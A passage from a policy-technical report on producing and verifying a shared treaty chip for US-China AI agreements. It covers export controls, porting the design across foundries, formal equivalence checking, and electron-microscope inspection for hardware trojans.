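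BIS overrode the exemption for the three firms for about six weeks in 2025. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and in late May it sent the firms letters covering sales of EDA software to China regardless of node. Until BIS withdrew the letters in early July as part of a trade deal, the firms needed a licence to sell to a Chinese team working on a 180 nm chip, just as they did for one working on an AI accelerator.

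China's largest EDA company, Empyrean, offers a full set of tools for analog chips but is weaker in large digital designs. A small treaty chip needs less capable software than a phone processor. Open-source tools, which anyone can download, can also take a digital design from RTL to layout on a few processes, including SkyWater's at 130 nm. These tools are the most realistic option for Russia, which has no complete commercial suite of its own.

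Licensed blocks are the smallest problem. Both countries have companies that design processors with RISC-V, a free instruction set, so a treaty chip needs no core from the British company Arm. American export rules do not apply to technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, including published RTL. High-speed circuits and memories are harder because suppliers design them for one process under confidential terms. The following table compares the position at 28 to 180 nm, excluding the extra licences that listed companies need.

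| Input | China's access to Western supply | Chinese substitute | Russian substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Dry machines open; most immersion machines need a licence | Dry to about 65 nm; immersion unproven | 350 nm |
| Etching and deposition | Mostly open | Good | Small series |
| Measurement | Mostly open | Partial | Very little |
| Parts and servicing | Open at plants that make no advanced chips | Partial | Second-hand parts |
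| Design software | Open | Partial, plus open-source tools | Open-source tools |
| Licensed blocks | Mostly open | Good for processors | RISC-V processors |

### The bill that would reach older machines

Republicans and Democrats introduced the *MATCH Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives and a companion bill in the Senate in April. The ban in the House text covers every immersion lithography machine, whatever its accuracy, for any buyer in China or Russia. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the ban is meant to cover tools for "advanced and legacy chips". The ban exempts existing Chinese plants that foreign companies own and operate, which would presumably include UMC's 28 nm plant in Xiamen.

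A second part of the bill matters more for chips of 65 nm and above, which need no immersion machines. It would deny licences for nearly all goods with an American connection, and for servicing, at any plant of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei or the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. "Servicing" includes remote diagnosis, training and software updates. SMIC and Hua Hong, the foundries that offer China's widest choice of mature processes, would lose foreign support even for their 180 nm lines.

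The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they did not, Washington would claim jurisdiction over their exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the bill, and Tom's Hardware reports that the revised version keeps the immersion ban and the five named companies. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that three House committee chairmen asked Congress on 12 November to put the bill into the annual defence act. Later that month, the Dutch foreign minister said his government was trying to stop it. As of early December, Congress had not decided.

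According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. ASML's finance chief argues that it would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. In the Hindustan Times article, a pseudonymous lithography specialist warns that, without ASML's servicing, a Chinese company would probably take over the installed machines, hire ASML's local staff and study the parts. ChinaTalk's guest Nick Brown, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, thinks that lithography machines are the hardest equipment for China to replace and that a cut-off would protect America's computing lead into the 2030s.

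Both sides of this argument may be right without changing the conclusion for a treaty chip. By one estimate, China has at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines. That is plenty for a first order of 28 nm chips, but replacing those chips ten years later might be difficult.

### Chinese-made chips at American sites

American rules could keep a Chinese-made treaty chip out of US data centres, even though BIS's own rules do not restrict imports from China. Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies and their contractors from procuring chips made by SMIC, YMTC or CXMT for critical uses. The ban, which does not name Hua Hong, begins in December 2027 and allows waivers. It does not cover a contractor's private purchases, so a commercial data centre could legally install a SMIC chip.

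The ban might not apply if China supplied the chips itself, because no American agency would be buying them. But the operator of a data centre that does secret government work would be unlikely to rely on that argument without a waiver.

Tariffs are a minor obstacle. The US duty on Chinese chips rose from 25% to 50% in 2025, and in December of that year the US Trade Representative announced a further duty, which starts at zero and is due to rise in June 2027. If the wafers for a million treaty chips cost $1 million, a 50% duty on that value would add $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the duty on chips does not apply when they are imported inside another product. A finished module might face a different duty.

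The Commerce Department has a broader power over foreign information technology, including data-hosting equipment. It has used this power against Chinese technology in connected cars. A Chinese-made device that reads the traffic of an American AI data centre would be an obvious candidate for a similar ban, so a treaty would need to rule out such a ban.

### What exemption a treaty chip would need

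Each side could make chips from the same published design and exchange some of them with the other. Publishing the design removes the need for a licence to share it, but sending American-made chips to China is harder. Section 744.23 requires a licence for most processors, however slow, if they will go into equipment for a Chinese "supercomputer". BIS's definition of that term is broad enough to include a cluster of a few thousand recent AI accelerators, which is where treaty chips would have to go. BIS would normally presume refusal, but it judges applications case by case if an unrestricted foreign product does the same job, and an identical Chinese chip might qualify.

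Inspectors would also need a licence to bring American test equipment into a SMIC plant, because SMIC is on the Entity List.

BIS could solve these problems with individual licences, but a later administration could withdraw them. A standing exception would be safer. Licence exception GOV already covers equipment for nuclear safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and BIS could extend it to inspections under an AI agreement. BIS would also have to amend section 744.23, under which no licence exception can override the supercomputer and advanced-plant rules.

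The MATCH Act would remove much of BIS's discretion here. Its only waiver is the 90-day extension, and it contains no exception for arms control. As introduced, it also covers plants of any company that has a joint development or "collaboration agreement" with one of the named Chinese firms, even if the plant is outside China. Under a literal reading, SkyWater's plant in Minnesota could lose its own supplies if the company developed a treaty chip with SMIC. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a treaty could not rely on everyone agreeing. Congress would have to write an exemption, or the Senate would have to approve a treaty whose terms take effect directly as US law and override the earlier statute. Without either step, the restrictions would remain until the act expired after five years.

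China would need to give matching permissions for its own chips, since it requires licences to export some security chips. The Netherlands and Japan would have to agree only if the exemption covered their machines or servicing.

### Would an exemption strengthen the rival's chip industry?

The objection is weak for finished chips. An order of 400 wafers is less than a thousandth of what SMIC can process in one month, and the design would be public anyway. SMIC might gain some reputation from making a chip that American inspectors had approved. The Federation of American Scientists has warned about deliberate flaws in Chinese-made hardware, and a foundry could advertise a treaty contract to counter that fear. This seems unlikely to change the industry's competitive balance, particularly if the approval covers individual batches rather than the company.

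An exemption for machines could also help the recipient make chips that have nothing to do with the treaty. An immersion machine can expose about 275 wafers an hour. If a 28 nm treaty chip needs 15 immersion exposures, 400 wafers would occupy the machine for about 22 hours. The machine could be used for other chips for the rest of the year, and SMIC already uses machines of this class to make AI processors for Huawei. An exemption for servicing would have the same problem, because a machine repaired for the treaty order can then be used for other customers' orders.

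Negotiators could limit the exemption to chips, design files and inspection equipment that leaves with the inspectors, and have each side make a few decades' supply of chips at the start. If China later needed foreign help to make more, that help would be easier to allow for a 65 to 180 nm design than for a 28 nm one. The older design needs only dry lithography machines, which are of little use for making AI processors and some of which China can already build.

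## Making one design in rival foundries and proving the results equivalent

If the United States and China each make the treaty chip at home, they start from the same RTL but end up with different layouts. Both sides need evidence that each layout does what the RTL describes. They can prove this mathematically for the digital logic, but the proof does not cover random-number sources, memory contents or the leakage of secrets through power consumption, which are harder to compare.

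### Why the layouts differ

Two processes with the same node name can have little else in common. SkyWater and IHP, a German research institute, both offer a 130 nm process, but SkyWater's shortest standard transistor gate is 150 nm long, while IHP's is 130 nm. The cells in SkyWater's most common library are about 2.7 micrometres tall and IHP's are about 3.8, so the rows of cells do not line up. IHP's process has seven metal layers, two of them thick, and SkyWater's has five plus a thin local one. Each foundry also has its own design rules, the minimum widths and gaps it can print reliably, and a layout for one plant would break the other's rules in thousands of places.

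Software does most of the porting for ordinary logic. Engineers rerun synthesis and layout with the new foundry's cells, and the software picks a different combination of gates because these cells differ in speed and size from the original foundry's.

Hard macros take more work to port. Foundries pack memory cells more tightly than their normal design rules allow, so the ported design has to use the new foundry's memory blocks. Fuses differ between foundries in material and in the voltage that burns them. A clock generator is analog, so an engineer has to redraw it and simulate it with the new transistors. A random-number source amplifies electrical noise, and a circuit that works well on one process may produce biased numbers on another.

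These macros can fill most of a chip. *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* (Henkes, Reith and colleagues) describes a security module from the German research project HEP. IHP made the module at 130 nm, with a RISC-V processor and an encryption accelerator. The first version measured 11.5 mm², of which eight blocks of working memory took up 10.2 mm². Moving the design to SkyWater would mean replacing those blocks, nearly nine-tenths of the area, with different memory. The team left out non-volatile memory and a trustworthy random-number generator because it found no suitable open-source designs. A treaty chip would probably need both, though fuses might be enough for the non-volatile memory.

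The designers of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, organised its RTL to make such moves easier. As OpenTitan's *lowRISC Hardware Primitives* explains, parts that depend on the process sit in small modules called primitives, each with a fixed name and fixed connections. Engineers can replace the inside of a primitive without editing the RTL around it. They can swap the analog circuits, the pads that connect the chip to the outside and the resistive memory in much the same way.

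For a treaty, this arrangement would identify which files may differ between the American and Chinese ports, and all other files should match byte for byte. However, if an engineer forgets to name an implementation, the build tool may pick one and print only a warning. OpenTitan advises users to treat that warning as an error. Partners can also keep their libraries private, so a treaty would have to give the other side access. OpenTitan's public example library uses ASAP7, a set of research cells for a process that no factory runs, so it demonstrates the method but not a real port.

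### How an equivalence check works

An equivalence checker searches for an input that makes two descriptions of a circuit behave differently. Synopsys' *What is equivalence checking* divides the job into setup, mapping and comparison.

In setup, the checker loads the RTL, the netlist and a file giving the logic function of every standard cell. In mapping, it pairs up the two circuits' registers, which each store a bit from one clock tick to the next. The checker then cuts both circuits at the registers, leaving blocks of logic without memory. Each register's output becomes an input to these blocks, and each register's input becomes an output to compare. If the paired registers start with the same values and the blocks always compute the same next values, the two circuits match at every clock tick.

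To compare two versions of a block, the checker joins them into one circuit, called a miter, which feeds both the same inputs. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, compares each pair of outputs, and an OR gate combines the results. The versions are equivalent exactly when the OR gate's output is always 0 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*). The checker turns the miter into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether that output can ever be 1.

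### A worked example

Suppose the RTL asks for *a* XOR *b*. At the first foundry, the synthesis software builds it from four NAND gates (a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1):

- *n* = NAND(*a*, *b*)
- *p* = NAND(*a*, *n*)
- *q* = NAND(*b*, *n*)
- *x* = NAND(*p*, *q*)

At the second foundry, the software uses a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, and a combined cell from that foundry's library:

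- *r* = NOR(*a*, *b*)
- *y* = NOT((*a* AND *b*) OR *r*)

The miter's output is *m* = *x* XOR *y*.

| *a* | *b* | *n* | *p* | *q* | *x* | *r* | *y* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is always 0, so the circuits are equivalent. A real block may have 100 inputs, and a table with 2^100 rows is too long to list, so the solver has to use the structure of the circuit instead.

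Here it could assume that *m* = 1, which means that *x* and *y* differ. If *y* = 1, exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. If it is *a*, then *n* = 1, *p* = 0 and *x* = 1, which equals *y*. The case for *b* works the same way. If *y* = 0, then *a* and *b* are equal. Whether both are 0 or both are 1, *p* and *q* are 1, so *x* = 0, which again equals *y*. Every case contradicts the assumption, so *m* can never be 1.

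If a saboteur replaces the second foundry's cells with a single OR gate, the solver returns *a* = 1, *b* = 1, where XOR gives 0 and OR gives 1. The solver can also find changes that testing would almost certainly miss. If extra gates flip an output only when a 64-bit bus carries one secret value, a random test has a 1 in 2^64 chance of hitting that value, but a solver can work backwards from the output to find it. If the saboteur hides the trigger behind a calculation too hard for the solver to reverse, the check would end without a proof, which a treaty should count as a failure.

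YosysHQ's *Getting Started* runs an open-source checker, EQY, on a processor and an altered copy. EQY splits the design into 44 parts, fails to prove one of them equivalent and records the signals in the failing case. The run takes 18 seconds.

### Where the proof gets difficult

Multipliers are hard for solvers to verify. According to Chen and colleagues, modern solvers cannot prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers are equivalent. Exact simulation takes four minutes, but its memory use doubles with each extra input. Their tool switches between solving and simulation. It works through the miter from the inputs, merging internal wires that it proves equivalent, which leaves less of the circuit for the final proof.

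Hashing needs mostly additions and simple logic, but the usual public-key signatures need large multiplications. Designers could build the large multipliers from small ones and keep the same internal structure in both ports, which would give the checker many matching wires to merge.

Synthesis software can also change the codes a circuit uses to store its state. YosysHQ's *Reference for .eqy file format* describes how users can give the checker the new codes. Some software moves registers from one side of a gate to the other to gain speed, which also complicates the pairing. A treaty could ban both changes if the parties accept a slightly slower chip.

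If each country compares its netlist with the RTL, both netlists can pass and still differ from each other. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains that the check works in one direction, confirming only that the netlist does what the RTL allows. The RTL may leave some choices open, such as a register's value at power-up, so the American chip could start with a 0 and the Chinese chip with a 1. To prevent this, the agreed RTL should give every register a reset value and leave no other result undefined.

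The treaty would also have to name the proof method. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* warns that one command uses a "weak definition" of equivalence. The command proves that two circuits will not diverge once they have agreed for a set number of clock ticks, but not that they agree at the start. YosysHQ's *EQY Strategies* notes that one of EQY's methods cannot prove some parts equal, so engineers may need to try another method before they suspect sabotage.

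### Checking the checker

Anyone can check a disagreement that a solver finds by testing the input it returns. A report that no such input exists can't be checked this way, so a bug or a backdoor could produce a false pass. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports false results of this kind from several solvers, including the widely used z3, and flaws in three programs that check proofs.

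The remedy is a certificate that records the solver's reasoning. In the LRAT format, which *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced, each step adds a statement and lists the earlier ones that justify it. Philipp illustrates this with four statements that cannot all be true: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The certificate needs two steps. The first derives x from the first two statements. The second combines x with the third statement to get y, and x and y together contradict the fourth.

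A program that checks such a certificate does not have to search, so it can be small enough for its programmers to prove it correct. The United States and China could each write one and run it on the other's certificates, without having to trust the solver or the company that sold it.

But the certificate covers only the formula given to the solver. A rigged program could leave a register out of the miter, and the solver would then produce a valid proof about the wrong circuit. Each side should therefore write its own software for reading netlists and building miters. *EquivFusion* (2026) describes a tool that can export a miter in several formats for different solvers. Running more than one solver protects against a faulty one, but users still rely on a single program to build the miter.

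### Trusting the design software

Synthesis and layout software need less trust if someone else checks their output. For layout, a check called layout versus schematic (LVS) extracts the transistors and connections from the drawn shapes and compares them with the netlist. Ideally, the checking tools would come from a different company than the design tools, and each state would run its own checking tools.

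Some malicious circuits would not change any output that the checker compares. For instance, a loop of gates that switches in time with a key's bits could broadcast the key as radio noise while the chip worked normally. Inspectors should ask for a list of all unmatched registers and all gates that drive nothing, and reject any that the designers cannot explain.

OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* claims that people can inspect open-source design tools to make sure they add no trojans. This seems optimistic for programs of that size. Also, the program an engineer runs may not match the source code the inspectors read.

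Reproducible builds deal with the mismatch. Each party compiles the published source code and should get a bit-for-bit identical program. Each then runs the program on the agreed RTL with the same settings and should get an identical layout file. OpenROAD's tools suit this approach because they produce a layout from RTL without human intervention. If the files match, nobody has edited the layout by hand. But a trojan in the shared source code would appear in everyone's copy, so the parties would still need independent checks of the netlist and layout.

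HEP's designers used open tools for only part of the process. They added test circuits with commercial software and ran the design-rule and LVS checks with proprietary software. Neither check found a fault. IHP then used its own tools to add dummy metal to empty areas. Fabs do this to keep the wafer flat during polishing, but the masks then contain shapes missing from the designers' file. Inspectors who compare a finished chip with its layout therefore need the file that includes these shapes.

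The parties also need access to each foundry's process kit, and most kits are confidential. Flashbots' *ZTEE* suggests that a foundry let several verifiers run the layout software themselves and state publicly whether the result matches the foundry's file. One honest verifier could expose a mismatch. Flashbots acknowledges that this is weaker if the foundry picks the verifiers, but a treaty could let each state appoint its own.

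Designers who use closed kits can still publish their RTL. The hardware designer Andrew Huang, writing on bunniestudios, describes plans for a 22 nm security chip with open RTL for the critical blocks. The foundry's terms kept the mask shapes secret, and the chip's internal bus came from closed software. Huang suggests feeding random data to both the finished chip and a simulation of the RTL, since any difference in their outputs could reveal hidden logic. This would be a useful extra test, but it would probably miss a trojan that activates only on one particular value.

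### What the proof leaves out

The equivalence check treats analog blocks as black boxes and compares only their connections. A random-number source with predictable output would have the same connections as a sound one, so each version needs its own design review and statistical tests. Even ordinary cells need simplified models. In a demonstration, YosysHQ (2023) replaced the parts of the cell models that sense the power supply with parts that assume the power is always good. A proof that relies on such models cannot show what happens if the host lowers the voltage.

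The check also does not cover timing. If a signal arrives late, the register stores the wrong bit even though the logic is correct. Engineers check timing with separate software, which relies on the foundry's own figures for each cell. A slow clock gives them more margin. HEP aimed for only 25 MHz because a bug had forced the team to turn off the step that chooses cell sizes.

Two chips can have equivalent logic but different memory contents. Changing one instruction in the start-up code might be enough to make a chip skip a signature check. The parties would therefore need to compare the read-only memory in both layouts, and read back the fuses and firmware after manufacture.

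The equivalence check can also miss problems in test circuits. To test chips quickly, engineers link the registers into a scan chain, through which a tester can load or read the chip's internal state. They often add the chain after synthesis and run the equivalence check with test mode off. Henkes and colleagues warn that an unprotected scan chain can expose cryptographic keys. They also report using optical probing to locate the registers in a chain, and say an attacker could then read the registers' data even with test mode disabled. A treaty chip should at least erase its keys when test mode starts, and the parties could verify this with a separate proof.

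#### Leakage that depends on the layout

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker can sometimes recover a key from these variations. Designers counter this with masking, which splits a secret into random parts so that no single wire carries it. But the layout can undermine masking. If one gate is slower than its neighbour, a wire may briefly carry a mixture of two parts, and wires that run side by side can affect each other. Moving the design to another foundry changes all these delays and distances.

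HEP's team tested its masked encryption circuit on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, and found it secure. The team planned to repeat the tests on the finished chips. The FPGA result is encouraging, but it does not establish that IHP's version is secure. Even if IHP's version tested well, each port to another foundry, such as SkyWater or SMIC, would need its own measurements.

Synthesis can also remove protection without changing the logic. Suppose a chip does a calculation twice and raises an alarm if the results differ, in case an attacker has disturbed one of them. The results always match without interference, so the synthesis software may treat the alarm as always 0 and delete it along with the second calculation. The design would still pass the equivalence check.

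To prevent this, OpenTitan tells engineers to mark the gates that synthesis must keep and to count them afterwards in a small test design. A script automates some of the checks, but OpenTitan still calls for a final manual inspection.

### Designs made at more than one foundry

Engineers have moved open-source processors between foundries many times. Gurkaynak (2023) lists chips from the PULP research project that contain CVA6, a RISC-V core previously called Ariane. TSMC and UMC made some of these at 65 nm, GlobalFoundries at 22 nm and IHP at 130 nm. The rest of the design differs from chip to chip, so this is stronger evidence that a core can be moved than that a complete design can.

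KianV, another open RISC-V design, comes closer to a port of a whole chip. Ansell (2026) reports in *Taping Out KianV* that a small version went to both SkyWater and IHP on shared production runs. A larger version that can run Linux went to GlobalFoundries at 180 nm. Starting Linux in a gate-level simulation of this version took a month and tested only one sequence of inputs, whereas an equivalence proof covers every input.

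A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has made versions of an open design called retroSoC on two processes. *Open Source EDA + Open Source IP + Domestic Process* (ECOS Team, 2025) describes a 110 nm version from an unnamed Chinese foundry. The chip has a small RISC-V core called PicoRV32, 128 KB of memory and a clock speed of up to 192 MHz. *ECOS Studio* (Wang, 2026) reports that a 55 nm version runs at 100 MHz.

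The 55 nm process belongs to ICsprout, a foundry that Zhejiang's provincial government and Zhejiang University set up in 2021, according to ECOS Team (2025). ICsprout released a process kit for it in October 2025 under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share the kit. The kit includes design rules, transistor models and standard cells, but it lacked memory blocks and a clock generator at release. ICsprout called it a preview, banned its use for commercial mass production and expected to support only small test batches for the foreseeable future. F-Si (2025), the account of the Free Silicon Conference, gave a price of $1,400 to $5,600 per square millimetre. The kit would suit a trial, but the treaty chips would need a qualified process.

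Efabless, an American company, put the same PicoRV32 core on early chips from SkyWater, so at least one open processor has been made in both American and Chinese foundries. No published proof seems to compare the two netlists. Researchers could rehearse this publicly by porting the core to SkyWater's open 130 nm kit and ICsprout's open 55 nm kit, then publishing both netlists and the certificates.

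### One layout or a port for each party

A treaty could require a single layout on a single process, or a single RTL that each party ports to its own process.

With a single layout, inspectors need only one set of reference images and one main evaluation of leakage. Chips from different plants should look alike under a microscope, so inspectors could compare them directly. But the United States and China would have to run the same process. One side could license it from the other, but it would then be using a process whose weak points its rival knows better.

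They could instead draw one layout that follows both foundries' design rules. MOSIS, an American service that pooled small chip orders, published generic rules that worked at several foundries, with versions down to about 180 nm. A shared layout wastes some area, and the memories and analog circuits would probably still need separate versions.

Separate ports of the design let each country use a plant it already has. The nodes need not match, because an equivalence check compares only logic. The United States could use 90 or 130 nm at SkyWater's cleared plant while China used 55 nm, so the parties would not have to settle on the smallest node they share. A hidden weakness in one foundry's cells would not carry over to the other chip. A module containing one chip from each foundry could also compare their outputs, as Aarne and Petrie propose, though it would have to compare finished messages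 if the chips ran at different speeds.

The price is a second layout to image, a second random-number source to test and a second round of leakage measurements. Each country would also have to show its rival a process kit that is normally confidential. (A flaw in the agreed RTL would appear in every chip under either policy.)

Separate ports look like the better choice for the United States and China. Making and testing a second set of macros should cost far more than proving the logic equivalent a second time. Designers can limit the cost of the macros by using one type of memory, one random-number source and as few other analog circuits as possible. A single layout would suit a group of allies that already trust the same foundry.

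## Imaging a finished chip and comparing it with its layout

Equivalence proofs and layout checks only compare files. To check whether a foundry made what the layout file describes, inspectors have to take some finished chips apart and photograph them with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface. Researchers have done this for chips across the range from 180 to 28 nm, and software now does most of the comparison. The process destroys the chip, and it produces more errors at 28 nm than at most coarser nodes.

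### Opening the chip

Most chips come in plastic packages, which technicians dissolve with acid. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, reports that teams often sacrifice one chip at the start by cutting straight down through it. The cut edge shows the material and thickness of each layer, which helps the team choose how to remove the layers. According to *CRESS* (2026), measurements from the cut can also identify the manufacturing process if the team has a database of known processes. An inspector could use these measurements to check that the foundry used the agreed process.

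The team can then work from the top or the back. From the top, it photographs each layer and then removes it by polishing, chemical etching or ion bombardment, a process called delayering. The team has to keep the surface flat across the whole chip and stop at the right depth, because removing material for a few moments too long can erase part of the layer below.

Imaging the chip from the back is simpler. The team removes the bulk silicon until the underside of the transistors is visible, then photographs that one layer. The pictures show every logic cell but not the wiring above them.

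A scanning electron microscope (SEM) captures only a small patch of the chip at a time, so it takes a grid of overlapping pictures. Software stitches them together by matching the overlaps, then adjusts the whole mosaic to spread out small alignment errors. After delayering, the software also has to align the images of the different layers so that each via, a vertical connection, meets the right wires.

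### The Red Team and the Blue Team

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of this method. The team inspected four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team had both the layout files and the finished silicon. The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so they edited the layout files (innovations-report, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). The chips then differed from their files as if a foundry had tampered with them.

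The Red Team made ten changes to each file. According to *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the project's public dataset, four of the ten replaced a logic cell with a filler cell, which occupies a gap between working cells and does no computing. The chip then had a logic cell where the file showed filler, as if someone had added a gate. The other six simulated replacing one logic cell with another of the same size. The Blue Team had to find these 40 changes among 3.4 million cells without knowing where they were.

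The Blue Team milled and etched each chip from the back and photographed it in tiles that overlapped by 10%. Pictures taken from the back are mirror images of the layout, so the software flipped them. It also corrected the stitched mosaic, which was slightly trapezoidal, so that the cells in the layout file lined up with those in the picture. It then cut out a small picture of every cell.

To find added gates, the software looked for vias at the positions of filler cells. Vias show up as bright dots in logic cells, and filler cells should have none. To find replaced gates, it used one cell of each type as a template and compared it with every other cell with the same label. Where whole images were too similar to tell apart, it compared only the via patterns. People then reviewed the cells the software flagged.

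| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area inspected (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
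| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The Blue Team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also caused most of the false alarms. There were 360 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, few enough that one person could probably look through them in a day.

Puschner and colleagues blamed the misses partly on noisy pictures. The 28 nm cell library was also larger and more complex, so more of its cells looked alike. Dust was a problem too, because a speck that hides part of one cell on an old chip can cover a whole row at 28 nm. The team suggested working in a clean room, using a microscope designed for imaging chips, and training machine-learning software to compare the cells.

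The test is a limited guide to treaty inspections. Six replacements per chip are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The Red Team also picked its replacements at random, whereas a saboteur would look for cells that are hard to tell apart. Because the Blue Team photographed only the cell layer, it could not have noticed a change made only to the wiring.

### Better microscopes or better cells?

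Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reused the same pictures to find out whether the microscope or the cell library caused the problem at 28 nm. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed most of the noise and left one pattern of dots for each type. They then compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions, scoring each pair from 0 (no vias match) to 1 (all match).

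The average score was about 0.35 to 0.37 at 90, 65 and 40 nm, and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs in the 28 nm library had identical via patterns, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nm and none at 65 nm. Most of these pairs were a gate and its logical opposite, such as XOR and XNOR. A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish them, because the vias are in the same places.

Cleaner patterns helped with the original test. The new method compares each cell with all plausible types and flags it if another type fits better than the one in the file. It found all six replaced cells on every chip, including the three the Blue Team had missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but rose slightly at 40 nm. At 65 nm they jumped from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore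 recommend using the old and new methods together.

All of this ran on a laptop. Finding the vias took 20 hours for the 28 nm chip and one hour for the 90 nm chip, mainly because the 28 nm chip's noisier images needed a slower algorithm. Manual review took two to four hours at every node.

Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers set the synthesis software not to use the pairs of cell types that no method could separate. In a trial design at 28 nm, banning the nine cell types involved raised area, delay and power by less than 0.05% each. A saboteur could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design.

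Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as nodes shrink. Four libraries are weak evidence for that, and the 40 nm library had fewer close matches than the 65 or 90 nm ones. Dorschel and colleagues also cite Liu and others, who found no identical via patterns in a 55 nm library. The library may matter as much as the node. A treaty's designers could run this comparison on each foundry's process kit before committing to a process, without photographing any silicon.

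### Checking the wires

A saboteur could leave every cell in place and connect one of them to the wrong wire. To catch this, inspectors need to remove the chip's layers one at a time, image the metal layers, and trace the wires. Software first decides which parts of each image are metal, a step called segmentation. A stray bright patch between two wires looks like a short circuit, and a speck of dirt can look like a break.

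In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted an image model from Meta to this task, using pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips with structures of about 200 to 20 nm. They counted only mistakes that would change the circuit, such as false shorts and breaks. When they trained the model on some pictures from all 14 chips, it made 0.62 errors per hundred wires on the remaining pictures. In a separate test, a model trained on seven of the chips made 5.53 errors per hundred wires on the other seven. The best earlier method they could reproduce made 22.25.

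Treaty inspectors would examine the same design repeatedly and could train the software on it, so the lower figure is the better estimate. At that rate, a chip with a million separate wire shapes would still produce about 6,200 errors. Most of these would show up as mismatches with the layout file, which a person would then check. Imaging a second chip would resolve many of them, since dust rarely lands in the same place on both chips.

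Once a laboratory has taken the pictures, ordinary computers are enough to analyze them, according to Walendy, e7p and Becker in *Unlocking Hardware Security*. Each state could therefore run its own software on its own pictures, and the two could argue over specific cells and wires.

### Recovering a netlist without a trusted layout

Inspectors may not have a layout file they trust. The foundry might refuse to reveal what is inside its standard cells, or the inspectors might suspect that someone altered the file as well as the chip. In either case, they can reconstruct the netlist from images of the chip alone.

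The opening, imaging and stitching steps are the same as before. The software then searches the transistor layer for patterns that recur thousands of times, since each is probably a standard cell. The team works out what each cell does by tracing how its transistors connect and matching the result against known gates. For example, four transistors can form a NAND gate or a NOR gate, depending on how they are connected. The software then follows the wires and vias from cell to cell and writes out the list of gates and connections.

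An equivalence checker could compare this recovered netlist with the agreed RTL. This would be the strongest check available to a suspicious state because it would not rely on the foundry's files at all. It is also the least tolerant of errors, because a single misread wire can make the comparison fail. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that manual correction is unavoidable and that perfect results require several copies of the chip.

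The published research mostly covers the nodes a treaty would use. Most recent papers that name a node deal with flat-transistor chips from 180 to 28 nm. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with fin-shaped transistors and none on the newer generation that has replaced them. National laboratories may be further ahead, but rivals could not easily agree to rely on secret methods.

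The public methods also need more testing. Karadağ and colleagues tried the 30 published sets of tools and data and could reproduce the main results of only seven. Images of real chips are scarce because companies keep their designs confidential, and *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes an attempt to use artificial images instead. Karadağ and colleagues would rather photograph chips made from open designs with open process kits, so that anyone could publish and check the results. A chip from SkyWater's open 130 nm process would suit this well.

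### How the work grows as features shrink

Imaging an area *A* with square pixels of side *p* takes *A*/*p*² pixels. One square millimetre takes 10 billion pixels at 10 nm per pixel, and 400 million, or 25 times fewer, at 50 nm. These pixel sizes roughly suit the two ends of the mature range, because the 90 nm wire spacing of a 28 nm chip spans nine 10 nm pixels and the 500 nm spacing of a 180 nm chip spans ten 50 nm pixels.

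Photographing ten layers of a whole chip 5 mm on a side produces 2.5 trillion pixels at the finer setting and 100 billion at the coarser one. At one byte per pixel, that is 2.5 terabytes or 100 gigabytes, and either would fit on a single disk.

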